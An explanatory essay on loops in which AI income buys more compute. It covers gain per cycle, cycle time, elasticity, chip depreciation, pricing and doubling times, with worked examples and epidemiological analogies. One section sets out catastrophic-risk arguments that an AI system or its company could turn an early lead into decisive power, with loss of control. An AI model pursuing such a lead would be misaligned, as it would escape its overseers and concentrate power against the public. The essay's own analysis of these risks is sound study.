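# Gain and cycle time in loops that turn AI capability into money and computing power

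## What the loop is and which two numbers describe it

An AI system can do work that people pay for, and its owner can spend the income on computing power to run more copies of the system or train a better one. Either should bring in more income, which buys more computing power. A shop grows by reinvestment in a similar way when it opens a second branch with the profits of the first. But a company that wants twice as many AI programmers needs roughly twice as many chips, whereas to double its human programmers it would have to find them, hire them and wait while they learn the job.

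*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI. People measure it in operations, chips, gigawatts or dollars of spending. The *loop* is the chain from capability to money to compute and back to capability.

For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision) might fix software bugs for small businesses. Its owner rents $1,000 of compute for a month and, after failed jobs, fees and taxes, has $1,200 to spend on compute for the next month. The owner could run 20 percent more copies, which pays off at once provided customers bring 20 percent more bugs. Or the owner could put the money towards training a better model, which pays off later through higher prices or jobs the old model could not do.

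*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, follows the chain for a single chip. If a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker, it might bring in $20 an hour or even $200, and investment in chips would run to trillions of dollars. The chain breaks when one more chip earns less than it costs to produce. This happened with electric lighting. Lamps were enormously useful, but people stopped buying more once they had enough. The figure to watch is therefore the *marginal return*, which is what the next dollar spent on compute brings in. It can be low even when the average return on all the money already spent is high.

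AI companies describe themselves in these terms. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation. The cycle compounds." Less than eleven months later, with sales growth reportedly stalled, a memo by co-founder Greg Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. Friar's description leaves out money from investors and lenders, which can keep compute growing whether or not the loop pays for itself. It also gives no growth rate, since "compounds" would be true of a loop that grew by 2 percent in a decade and of one that tripled every year.

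### Gain per cycle and cycle time

Two numbers separate those cases. The *gain per cycle* is the compute the owner holds or can afford at the end of one trip round the loop, divided by the compute at the start. For the bug-fixing agent it is 1,200 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2. The loop grows if the gain is above one, and if the gain is below one it shrinks unless someone adds money from outside.

The *cycle time* is how long it takes to go from having the compute to having the larger (or smaller) amount that its earnings pay for. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls it the generation time, by analogy with population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where the term means the average time that one person, infection or fission takes to produce the next. It can be much longer than a billing period. An agent's owner who rents compute by the hour might complete the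 loop in weeks, but Friar wrote that OpenAI has to commit years in advance to secure its compute.

Compound interest works the same way. The gain is one plus the interest rate for the period, and the cycle time is the length of the period. An account that pays 1 percent a month grows by 12.7 percent in a year, while one that pays 12 percent at the end of the year grows by 12 percent. The frequency hardly matters at these rates, but it matters a great deal when the gain is large. A loop that adds 50 percent to its compute every month multiplies it about 130-fold in a year, while adding 600 percent once at the end of the year would multiply it by seven.

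If every trip has the same gain *G* and the same cycle time *T*, then compute after a time *t* is the starting amount multiplied by *G* to the power *t*/*T*. The *doubling time* follows from this, and Ord gives the formula:

doubling time = *T* ÷ log₂ *G*

The base-2 logarithm of the gain is the number of doublings in one trip. A gain of 2 is one doubling and a gain of 4 is two, so, in Ord's example, a loop that doubles in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples in two seconds. A gain of 1.2 is 0.26 of a doubling, so the bug-fixing agent, at one trip a month, doubles its compute in about 3.8 months. At one trip a year, it would take about 3.8 years.

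A loop with a small gain can grow faster than one with a large gain if its cycle is short enough. A loop that gains 5 percent a week doubles in about 14 weeks, while one that multiplies its compute tenfold over five years has an average doubling time of 18 months. Gain and cycle time should still be reported alongside the doubling time, because they show how a loop can fail. If costs rise enough to take another 5 percent of the weekly loop's proceeds, its gain falls just below one and growth stops. The five-year loop could lose half its proceeds and still grow fivefold, but its owner has to survive five years before seeing any of them.

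### Growing and speeding up are different tests

Unlike a bank's interest rate, which is the same for large and small balances, a loop's gain can change as the loop gets bigger. The gain may fall because the agent's owner runs out of customers with bugs to fix, or rise because a larger budget pays for a much better model.

We can measure this with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that help to build better AI systems, and measures the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities of its steps. Suppose that 1 percent more compute raises capability by 0.5 percent, that 1 percent more capability raises income by 1.6 percent, and that 1 percent more income buys 1 percent more compute. The loop elasticity is then 0.5 × 1.6 × 1, or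 0.8. If an input acts by several routes at once, their contributions add up. The growth rate falls as the system grows if the total is below one, and rises if it is above one. At exactly one, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time.

A gain above one and an elasticity above one are easy to confuse because people loosely describe both as a feedback loop that "takes off". Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, separate them with a small example. A system has 200 units of input and produces 20 units of output. It reinvests a tenth of the output, 2 units, so its inputs grow by 1 percent. Later it has 400 units of input and must produce 40 units of output to keep growing at 1 percent. Growth rises to 1.25 percent if it produces 50 units and falls to 0.75 percent if it produces 30. The system grows in all three cases,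 with a gain a little above one, but its growth speeds up only if output more than doubles when input doubles, which means an elasticity above one.

In that example the inputs last from one cycle to the next, as chips do when a company owns them, and the relevant elasticity is that of the *newly added* input. The contrast is sharper with rented compute, because the owner starts each cycle with only what the last one earned. In the table below, the owner spends all the income from each cycle on compute for the next.

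| Income from one cycle | Loop elasticity | Compute at the start and after one, two and three trips | Gain on each trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × √compute | 0.5 | $100, $200, $283, $336 | 2.0, 1.41, 1.19 |
| 1.5 × compute | 1 | $100, $150, $225, $338 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| compute² ÷ 200 | 2 | $100, $50, $12.50, $0.78 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.06 |
| compute² ÷ 200, with a larger start | 2 | $400, $800, $3,200, $51,200 | 2, 4, 16 |

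The square-root loop starts with a gain above one and has an elasticity below one. It doubles the money on its first trip, growing faster than the steady loop beneath it, and then slows towards a ceiling of $400, where the gain is exactly one. Extrapolating from the first trip alone would badly overestimate its later growth.

The squared loop has the opposite combination when it starts with $100. Its elasticity is 2, so its gain rises with its size, but at $100 it loses half its money on a trip. As the loop shrinks, its gain falls further, and it collapses. If it starts with $400, the same loop grows explosively. The dividing line is $200, so an investor who adds enough money to lift the loop above $200 turns collapse into growth without changing the technology. This is the respectable argument for running an AI company at a loss. It works only if the elasticity is above one, and a loss-making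 company whose elasticity is below one looks the same from outside for a while.

No real loop keeps a constant elasticity forever. Cunningham and colleagues stress that a loop that is accelerating now will not necessarily accelerate later, since an input that the loop does not improve can become the bottleneck. But at least one loop passed the second test for a very long time. Davidson and colleagues point to the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. More people grew more food and thought of better ways to grow it.

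Speed alone is not enough to determine which test a loop passes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a threshold close to the elasticity test and concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a system has crossed it. In his basic model, more spending or more researchers can speed up progress without changing whether improvements amplify one another. Amplification may also be too slow to notice in a system that has only just crossed the threshold. Once research effort is large, the delay before an improvement comes back in a successor system limits how fast amplification can be.

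This confusion appears in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which ties explosive growth to increasing returns, then explains increasing returns as getting back more than a dollar of output for each dollar spent running AI models. This is the gain test, and the steady loop in the table passes it without ever speeding up, returning $1.50 on every dollar indefinitely.

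### What the money can feed

Money is one way for AI to contribute to better AI, and AI can also contribute directly, by doing the research. Much of the literature concentrates on the direct route, because it goes back to the idea of an intelligence explosion that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. The Oxford research institute Forethought divides that route into three kinds of feedback. As Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets them out, they are:

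- **Software.** AI improves training methods, data and the other parts of AI development that do not require new chips. The main delay is training a new model, at about three months.
- **Chip technology.** AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that each chip does more. Fitting new technology into factories and then printing a stock of new chips takes many months.
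- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more chips, and the factories that make them. A new factory takes years.

The money loop can feed all three. Income pays for the chips on which a company's researchers, human or artificial, run their experiments. Chip designers use the revenue from chip sales to fund their next design, and large enough orders lead manufacturers to build another factory. Economic models have begun to include this channel. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines a technological feedback loop across research sectors with an economic one "in which higher output finances further research", and finds that growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

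Such a model can describe a whole economy or one company. Cunningham and colleagues use the same symbol for national output or the revenue of a single AI firm. They consider the firm-sized loop clearly under way already, because a firm that earns more can afford more chips and is too small to raise their price much. But they leave economic feedback out of their main numerical estimate, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Leaving it out seems right as a first approximation, because the software research loop can run inside a lab on chips the company already has, without any sales, while the money loop is delayed until customers pay and suppliers deliver.

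### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

According to some arguments about catastrophic risk, an AI system, or the company that controls it, could gain decisive power by turning an early advantage in one capability into money, the money into compute, and the compute into a lead that nobody else could close. 80,000 Hours imagines a single company with 10 or 100 times the intellectual capacity of today's entire scientific community, and lists sudden loss of control and concentration of power as the main dangers of a fast takeoff. Forethought thinks that software feedback could concentrate power in one country or even one company, while feedback through chip technology and chip production would spread it among the many firms and countries that make chips. The money loop supports this kind of argument only if it is both profitable and fast. If the gain is below one, the loop depends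 on investors, who can stop paying. If the gain is high but the cycle is slow, rivals have time to copy the capability and governments have time to react. Ord argues that faster progress in AI research widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. For example, if two companies are on the same growth path and one is three months ahead, the leader has 9 percent more compute than the rival when compute doubles every two years, and eight times as much when it doubles every month.

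## Calculating the gain per cycle after losses

The bug-fixing agent turned $1,000 of compute into $1,200 after failed jobs, fees and taxes. To check a figure like that, we need to follow the money through every step and see how much each one takes. Choose a unit (dollars of compute, or operations), list the steps from the compute at the start of a cycle to the compute at the end, put a factor on each step and multiply. If some of the old compute outlasts the cycle, add it to the result:

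gain = (1 − *d*) + *v* × *m* × *s* × *q*

- *d* is the share of the old compute that wears out, or whose rental expires, during the cycle.
- *v* is the revenue per dollar of compute over the cycle, with idle hours and failed jobs counted in.
- *m* is the share of revenue left after every cost except compute, such as wages, electricity, payment fees and taxes.
- *s* is the share of that remainder which the owner spends on more compute.
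- *q* is the compute obtained per dollar, relative to the normal price. A buyer who pays about 5 percent over the normal price has a *q* of 0.95.

Each loss belongs in only one factor. An owner's electricity bill goes into *m*, but the yearly depreciation charge in the owner's accounts does not, because *d* already accounts for it. Monthly rent also stays out of *m*, because the reinvested money pays the next month's rent.

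### Renting and owning

Suppose the agent's owner rents compute by the month. Nothing remains when the month ends, so *d* is 1 and the first term disappears. The $1,000 of compute brings in $2,000 (*v* = 2), and other costs take 40 percent of that (*m* = 0.6), leaving the $1,200. If the owner reinvests 95 percent of the remainder (*s* = 0.95) and pays a small premium for compute (*q* = 0.95), the new compute is worth $1,083 at the normal price, and the gain is 1.08. If other costs take half the revenue instead, the gain is 0.90 and the loop shrinks.

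Suppose a company starts a one-year cycle with $1 million of chips. A quarter of them wear out during the year (*d* = 0.25). The fleet brings in $800,000 (*v* = 0.8), half of which is left after other costs (*m* = 0.5). The company reinvests 90 percent of that (*s* = 0.9) and pays a premium that cuts its buying power by a tenth (*q* = 0.9). It adds $324,000 of chips to the $750,000 that survived, for a gain of 1.07.

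The two gains are nearly equal, but the renter's is for a month and the owner's is for a year. Twelve months at the renter's rate would multiply its compute by 2.6. The two loops also respond differently to trouble:

| Change | Renter's monthly gain | Owner's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute halves | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Other costs take another tenth of revenue | 0.90 | 1.01 |
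| Compute costs a third more | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Chips last three years instead of four | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| The owner reinvests everything | 1.14 | 1.11 |

For the renter, a 10 percent fall in any one of *v*, *m*, *s* or *q* cuts the gain by 10 percent, so the most important factor to watch is the one that could change most. That is usually *v*, the revenue per dollar of compute, which can halve when a competitor cuts its prices. By contrast, reinvesting the last 5 percent of the money adds only about 5 percent to the gain. The share left after other costs can also fall sharply, because a small rise in those costs can remove a large part of what remains.

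An owner breaks even when *v* × *m* × *s* × *q* equals *d*. In the example, the owner's revenue could fall by 23 percent before its compute began to shrink, compared with 8 percent for the renter. After a year with no revenue, the owner would still have three quarters of its chips, though it might still owe a lender for them.

Whether to rent or buy depends on how long the owner will need the compute. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) looks at a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that costs about $3 million. At the on-demand prices that cloud providers quoted in October 2025, renting the rack for a year cost more than buying it and running it for a year. A company bringing in 80 cents a year per dollar of hardware, as in the example, would have earned more by renting out its hardware at those prices.

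But most rentals go through longer contracts at lower prices. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-market research firm SemiAnalysis, puts a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 chip at $1.70 an hour in October 2025. That is about $14,900 a year for a chip that cost about $26,000, according to the research group Epoch AI, or 57 cents of yearly rent per dollar of chip price. At that rent, buying is cheaper than renting only for someone who will use the chip for more than 21 months, and longer once the server and power are included. The comparison is rough because the H100 is older than the chips in the rack. Still, SemiAnalysis reports that owners who rent out chips on four- and five-year contracts mostly lock in yearly percentage returns in the teens, far from recovering their full investment in a year.

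AI labs sign most of those long contracts. A lab with a long contract is more like an owner than a month-to-month renter, because it keeps the compute for years and owes the rent whether or not customers come. For such a lab, it makes more sense to include the rent in other costs and let *d* be the share of its contracts that expire in the cycle.

For owned chips, *d* depends on how long they last. A fleet of chips with evenly spread ages loses a quarter of them each year if they last four years and a sixth if they last six. Cloud companies' accounts assume four to six years. The investor Michael Burry thinks two or three is realistic, which would put the gain in the example between 0.82 and 0.99. According to National Law Review, Burry estimates that the shorter lives could reduce the big cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion over a few years starting in 2026. In 2025,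 Amazon shortened its estimate of how long some of its servers would last, while Meta lengthened its own.

Most chips become uneconomic before they break. Fortune (2026) reports a test by which a chip is obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital. This is a good test of whether the purchase was wise. But an owner who has already paid for the chip should keep it running as long as it brings in more than its running costs and there is no better use for its space and power. A chip counts as surviving while both conditions hold.

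Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued that running H100s where power is scarce would become untenable "at any rental price" once Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, arrived in volume. By March 2026, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen almost 40 percent, to $2.35, and SemiAnalysis knew of customers renewing H100 contracts through 2028. Longer estimates of chip life look closer to the truth for now, but they depend on a shortage that may not last.

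An owner who measured *d* during fast growth would also underestimate it badly, because most of the chips would be new. If a company doubles its purchases every year and its chips last five years, only about 3 percent of its fleet reaches the end of its life in the next year. When purchases level off, that share rises to 20 percent.

### How the factors change as the loop grows

Twice as many copies of the agent do roughly twice as much work. If customers will buy it all at the old price, revenue also doubles and *v* doesn't change. Otherwise the owner has to cut the price, and revenue depends on the *price elasticity* of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. At an elasticity of one, the extra sales just offset the lower price, so revenue stays the same.

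*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated this elasticity from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models. It compared providers that sell the same model and change their prices from day to day, and found elasticities just above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, the agent's owner would have to cut the price by 47 percent to sell twice as much work, and revenue would rise by only 6.5 percent. Revenue per dollar of compute would fall from $2 to about $1.07, and the monthly gain from 1.08 to 0.58.

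This is probably too pessimistic for the long run, because developers need months to build products around a cheaper model, and day-to-day price changes cannot capture that delayed response. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, finds that demand is fairly insensitive to price overall, but with some evidence that developers use very cheap, fast models for far more tasks. However, customers can switch between providers of the same model more easily than they can find new uses for AI, so the elasticity for the whole market could be lower than the one Demirer and colleagues measured.

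Sellers have kept prices up mainly by offering better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the best capability available in 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold, while the average price customers pay per token (the unit of text AI companies use to measure and bill output) has stayed roughly constant. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. An agent that does the same jobs a year from now may therefore earn a fifth to a tenth as much per job. Its *v* will then fall unless the compute it needs per job falls just as fast.

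#### Train once, deploy many

A company pays to run every copy of a model, but it pays only once for the training they all share. The compute for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Suppose each dollar spent on running the model brings in $2. If the company spends $500 million on running it, revenue is $1 billion on $1 billion of compute, and *v* is 1. If it spends $2 billion on running the same model at the same prices, revenue is $4 billion on $2.5 billion of compute, and *v* is 1.6.

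A larger company can also afford to train a better model. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu built an argument for increasing returns on this in 2025, published by Epoch AI under the name "train once, deploy many". Let *T* be the compute used to train a model and *I* the compute used to run it (*inference* compute). They make two assumptions about the output *f*(*T*, *I*):

- With the same model, twice the inference compute gives twice the output, because twice as many copies can run.
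- Developers can trade training compute for inference compute. If they divide *T* by some number *x*, they can keep output the same by multiplying *I* by *x* to the power *c*.

The trade is possible because a developer can, for example, train a small model for longer so that it is cheap to run, or save on training and have the model make several attempts at each task. Now apply the second assumption with *x* equal to *T*. This shrinks training compute to one unit and raises inference compute to *I* × *T*ᶜ. By the first assumption, output is proportional to inference compute, so

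*f*(*T*, *I*) ∝ *I* × *T*ᶜ

Epoch AI estimates that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. In its worked example, a company uses 10²⁶ operations each for training and inference. Doubling either the training or the inference compute doubles the output, so doubling both quadruples the output with twice the total compute.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. In practice, training and inference compute can substitute for each other only over a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that the argument still holds as long as substitution works while the ratio of training to inference compute stays within fixed bounds. But substitution cannot work at every scale, because a large enough stock of chips could then produce a token for less than one operation. At some level of training compute, the model is as good at the task as it will get, and returns are no longer increasing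 beyond that level. The value of *c* is also uncertain. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected give a value between 1 and 2, but they are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

Epoch AI also leaves out prices, which can determine the result for the money loop. If *c* is 1, doubling all compute quadruples output, but revenue has to double for *v* to stay the same. If the extra output is more of the same work, this requires a price elasticity of demand of at least 2. With an elasticity of 1.1, revenue would rise by only 13 percent. However, a better model can also do jobs that the old one failed at, and those jobs have their own customers.

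To show where increasing returns could lead, Epoch AI describes an economy in which AI makes chips and all of them go back into training and running AI. Growth in this economy keeps accelerating. In the gain formula, this example sets *d* to zero and the other loss factors to one. It also adds up training compute over time as if old training never lost its value. But models become outdated quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that none of OpenRouter's ten leading models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. A company that has to train a replacement every year should count the old model as worn out, along with its oldest chips.

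Recent growth shows some sign of increasing returns. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading AI companies' compute has been growing three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. But algorithms and customers' understanding of how to use AI improved over the same years, so we can't attribute the difference to compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats the relation between revenue and compute investment as an open question and calls for more work on measuring it. Until that work is done, the safest assumption for a forecast is a range of values for *v*, including some that fall as the loop grows.

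### Falling compute prices

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, so the gain now depends on whether we measure it in operations or dollars. Suppose that, for the company that owns its chips, a dollar buys 49 percent more operations at the end of the year than at the start. Measured in operations, its new chips add 0.48 instead of 0.32, and the gain is 1.23. Measured in dollars, the gain is 0.83, because replacing its surviving chips would now cost half of the original outlay.

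Both figures are correct. If the price of AI work falls as fast as the price of compute, the company will finish the year with 23 percent more computing power and 17 percent less revenue. Operations are the better unit for estimating how capable the company's AI can become, and dollars are better for judging whether the company can pay its bills.

Resale prices combine wear with the falling price of computing power in the same way. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found from second-hand prices that by March 2026 Nvidia's A100 chip had lost 84 percent of its value since its release in 2020, an average of 27 percent a year. When new chips improve by 49 percent per dollar in a year, a chip in perfect condition loses a third of its replacement value, so falling prices could account for the A100's whole loss. The older V100 had lost more than 99 percent of its value and sold for $60, but it could still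 do as many operations as when it was new. The study used V100s to run a language model with 70 billion parameters. An estimate that takes *d* from resale prices should therefore leave the price fall out of *q*, or it will count the same change twice.

The improvement a particular buyer gets in a given year may be far from 49 percent. Performance per dollar rose at only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips replaced older ones. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay little more than the cost of making them, so their *q* can be far above that of Nvidia's customers. On paper, Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300.

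Rents can rise even while chips get cheaper to buy. The jump in H100 rents between October 2025 and March 2026 cut a renter's *q* by 28 percent, which lowers the monthly gain in the example from 1.08 to 0.78. The same jump helped owners because it kept old chips worth running and so lowered *d*.

Confusing the two units can reverse a conclusion. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a company that pays once to train a language model and again for every token it sells. They work out how fast the most profitable training budget grows as chips and algorithms improve. If the price customers will pay rises with the logarithm of the model's quality, that budget grows at most about 4.1-fold a year. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, which they conclude is too fast to be profitable under that assumption.

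However, their limit applies to dollars, while the fivefold growth is in operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, which is within the limit. This does not prove that the spending is profitable, especially as the company in the model has a monopoly. If chips stopped improving, the limit would fall to threefold, below the current growth in costs.

### Common errors

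**Using the average return instead of the marginal one.** The gain formula uses average revenue per dollar of compute, which is right for a completed cycle, but it is a mistake to assume that compute not yet bought will earn the same. Suppose the agent's owner has $1,000 of compute bringing in $2,000 a month, and each further dollar of compute brings in only 50 cents. The first month's gain is 1.08, the next is 1.02, and the loop stalls at about $1,114 of compute. Average revenue per dollar is still $1.85 at that point, which hides the problem. Dividing the *change* in revenue by the *change* in compute reveals the lower return.

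This can happen even when a company charges the most profitable price. In Hao and Merrill's model, the price falls steadily as the company sells more tokens. If nobody will pay more than $10 per million tokens and running the model costs $2 per million, the most profitable price is $6. At that price, the company's revenue is three times its running costs, but selling another million tokens would add only $2 of revenue, because the company would have to lower the price of all the others.

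The average return can also be misleadingly low, because a fleet with a poor average may include a group of machines worth expanding. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) compares groups of machines that run AI models and finds that, at the busiest hour, those handling short requests produced 12 times as many tokens per machine as those handling long ones. But tokens are only a rough measure of revenue, since a customer may pay much more for an answer about a long contract than for one about a short email.

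**Counting outside finance as earnings** overstates the gain. If the agent's other costs take half its revenue, $1,000 of compute leaves enough to buy $902 worth for the next month. If an investor funds another $300 of compute, the total is $1,202, and the gain appears to be 1.20 when it is really 0.90. In the accounts, spending on compute exceeds the cash that the business generates, and growth stops in the first month without new money. This is normal for AI labs. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, rather than current revenue, pay for most of what the labs spend. A better model does help a lab raise money, so capability also leads to compute through investment. It is best to report the gain both with and without outside money.

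Wear is the easiest cost to forget. Without it, the company that owns its chips appears to have a gain of 1.32 instead of 1.07, and it won't see the error in its bank balance until the chips need replacing. Idle time is also easy to forget. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) spreads the price of a chip over a three-year life and gets 64 cents an hour, assuming the chip runs around the clock. If the chip is busy 70 percent of the time, the cost is 92 cents per useful hour.

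A loop can grow and still return less than the cost of capital, which is what investors or lenders could have earned elsewhere. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026), revenue from AI hardware has to cover a year's share of the purchase price, the running costs and a return on the capital invested. For an owner who reinvests everything at the normal price, this means a gain of at least one plus the cost of capital. The company in the example would have a gain of 1.15 on those terms, so it could satisfy investors who expect 10 percent a year but not those who expect 20.

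**Extrapolating one good month.** Suppose a large customer pushes the agent's revenue to $2.50 per dollar of compute for one month, and it is $1.80 in the other eleven. The good month has a gain of 1.35, which would multiply the owner's compute 38-fold if it lasted all year, but over the actual year compute grows only 2 percent. The gain over several cycles is the product of their individual gains, and averaging them gives too high an answer. For example, a month at 1.5 followed by a month at 0.6 averages 1.05, but the product is 0.9, so the owner has lost a tenth of the compute.

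Annualised revenue, which is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, can easily lead to this error. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter. Three more quarters of growth at that rate would have taken it past $500 billion by the end of 2026. But the same article reported that customers had already booked all the computing capacity due to come online before August or September.

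## Calculating the doubling time from the gain and the delays

To find when a loop with gain *G* and cycle time *T* has doubled its compute, set its growth, *G* to the power *t*/*T*, equal to 2 and take logarithms of both sides. The result is Ord's formula, written here with natural logarithms:

doubling time = *T* × ln 2 ÷ ln *G*

The constant ln 2 is about 0.693. The bug-fixing agent's owner, who rents compute and has a gain of 1.08 a month, doubles that compute in 9 months. The company that owns its chips and has a gain of 1.07 a year needs more than ten years to double its compute.

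A loop with a gain of 1.5 every 3 months doubles in 3 × 0.693 ÷ 0.405 = 5.1 months, while a loop with a gain of 3 every 24 months doubles in 24 × 0.693 ÷ 1.099 = 15.1 months. After two years, the loop with the smaller gain has completed eight cycles and grown almost 26-fold, while the other has completed one and tripled.

The doubling time is proportional to the cycle time and inversely proportional to the logarithm of the gain. Halving the cycle time therefore halves the doubling time, as does squaring the gain. Squaring a large gain requires a large increase, such as from 3 to 9, but squaring a gain close to one requires only a small increase, such as from 1.02 to about 1.04. So an owner whose loop barely makes a profit should usually work on margins first, and one whose loop triples its money should work on shortening the delays.

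A calculated doubling time is unreliable when the gain is close to one. If the renter's true gain is 1.03 instead of 1.08, compute doubles in 23 months instead of 9.

### Returns that arrive over several years

A single cycle time suits a rental that begins and ends with the month. Chips that a company owns earn their money back over years, and the first dollars to come back can go round the loop again while the rest are still on their way. Population biologists have the same problem, since a mother has her children at different ages and the eldest may have children of their own before the youngest is born. Their solution is the Euler–Lotka equation, which Leonhard Euler found in a special form in 1760 and Alfred Lotka generalised in the early twentieth century:

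1 = ∫ e^(−*rt*) *b*(*t*) d*t*

Here *b*(*t*) is the annual reinvestable return on a dollar of compute *t* years after the owner paid for it, and *r* is the growth rate we want to find. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ *r*.

In a self-financed loop, returns on earlier spending pay for everything the owner spends on compute today. If the loop grows steadily at rate *r*, spending *t* years ago was e^(−*rt*) times today's. The spending at each age, multiplied by its return and added up over all ages, equals today's spending. Dividing both sides by today's spending gives the equation.

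The function *b*(*t*) combines revenue, other costs, the share reinvested and the price of new compute. It also accounts for wear, because it drops to zero when a chip fails. The area under *b*(*t*) is the total return on a dollar over the life of the compute, and *r* is positive only if that total exceeds one. Investors call *r* the internal rate of return, the discount rate at which the present value of the returns equals the cost of the compute.

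Suppose a company pays for compute that arrives after 1.5 years and then returns 60 percent of its cost each year for 4 years. The total return is 2.4. The equation becomes

0.6 × e^(−1.5*r*) × (1 − e^(−4*r*)) ÷ *r* = 1

There is no simple formula for *r*, but trial and error in a spreadsheet gives 0.263, so the company's compute doubles in about 2.6 years. As a check, the four yearly payments of 60 cents, discounted at that rate, are worth 36, 27, 21 and 16 cents on the day the dollar is spent, which add up to one dollar.

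Changing one number at a time gives:

| Lead time (years) | Yearly return | Working life (years) | Total return | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 2.5 | 60% | 4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 80% | 4 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Receiving the compute a year sooner speeds up growth slightly more than raising the yearly return by a third, and much more than making the chips last 50% longer. The longer chip life adds the most to the total return, but the extra money comes too late to compound much.

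The total return is 2.4 in each of the first three rows, so in this calculation a delay slows growth but cannot stop it. In practice, a delay can also lower the return, because AI work gets cheaper every year and compute that arrives a year late may earn less from its first day.

The simple formula still works as an approximation. In the first row, the returns arrive 3.5 years after payment on average, and a gain of 2.4 every 3.5 years would double compute in 2.8 years. This estimate is slightly too long because it ignores the extra compounding from returns that arrive early. Using the full 5.5 years until the last dollar comes in as the cycle time gives 4.4 years, a much larger error.

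### The same equation in epidemics and reactors

Epidemiologists mostly use the equation in reverse, to calculate the reproductive number from how fast cases are growing. The reproductive number is how many people each case infects, and it corresponds to the total return on a dollar of compute. The generation interval, the time from one person's infection to that of someone they infect, corresponds to the time between spending the dollar and receiving a return.

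Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, used the equation to explain why textbooks gave two different formulas for the reproductive number *R*. If every interval has the same length *T*, *R* = e^(*rT*), which is the simple doubling formula rearranged. If the intervals follow an exponential distribution, with many short intervals and a few very long ones, *R* = 1 + *rT*. For a hepatitis C epidemic that grew at 9.6 percent a year with an average interval of 20 years, the first formula gives 6.8 infections per case and the second gives 2.9.

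They proved that equal intervals give the highest *R* for a given growth rate and average interval. Suppose half of all cases pass on the infection a little early and half a little late. The early half starts new chains of infection sooner, which more than makes up for the delay in the late half. An epidemic with varied intervals can therefore reach the same growth rate with fewer infections per case.

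The difference is small when the intervals vary little compared with the doubling time. In the 1918 influenza pandemic, cases in American cities typically grew at 20 percent a day, and data from Japanese households gave intervals averaging 2.85 days, with a standard deviation of 0.93 days. Equal intervals would imply an *R* of 1.77, and the observed spread gave 1.73. Wallinga and Lipsitch's rule is that the equal-interval formula overestimates *R* by less than 5 percent if the standard deviation of the intervals is below 46 percent of the doubling time.

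The rule also applies when an outsider estimates a company's total return from its growth. The arrival times of the returns in the first row of the table have a standard deviation of 1.15 years, or 44 percent of the doubling time, and the equal-interval formula gives a total return of 2.5, close to the true 2.4. With a lead time of half a year, the standard deviation is 65 percent of the doubling time, and the formula gives 2.65. Both estimates assume that the company grows on its own earnings, and they would be too high if investors paid for some of the growth.

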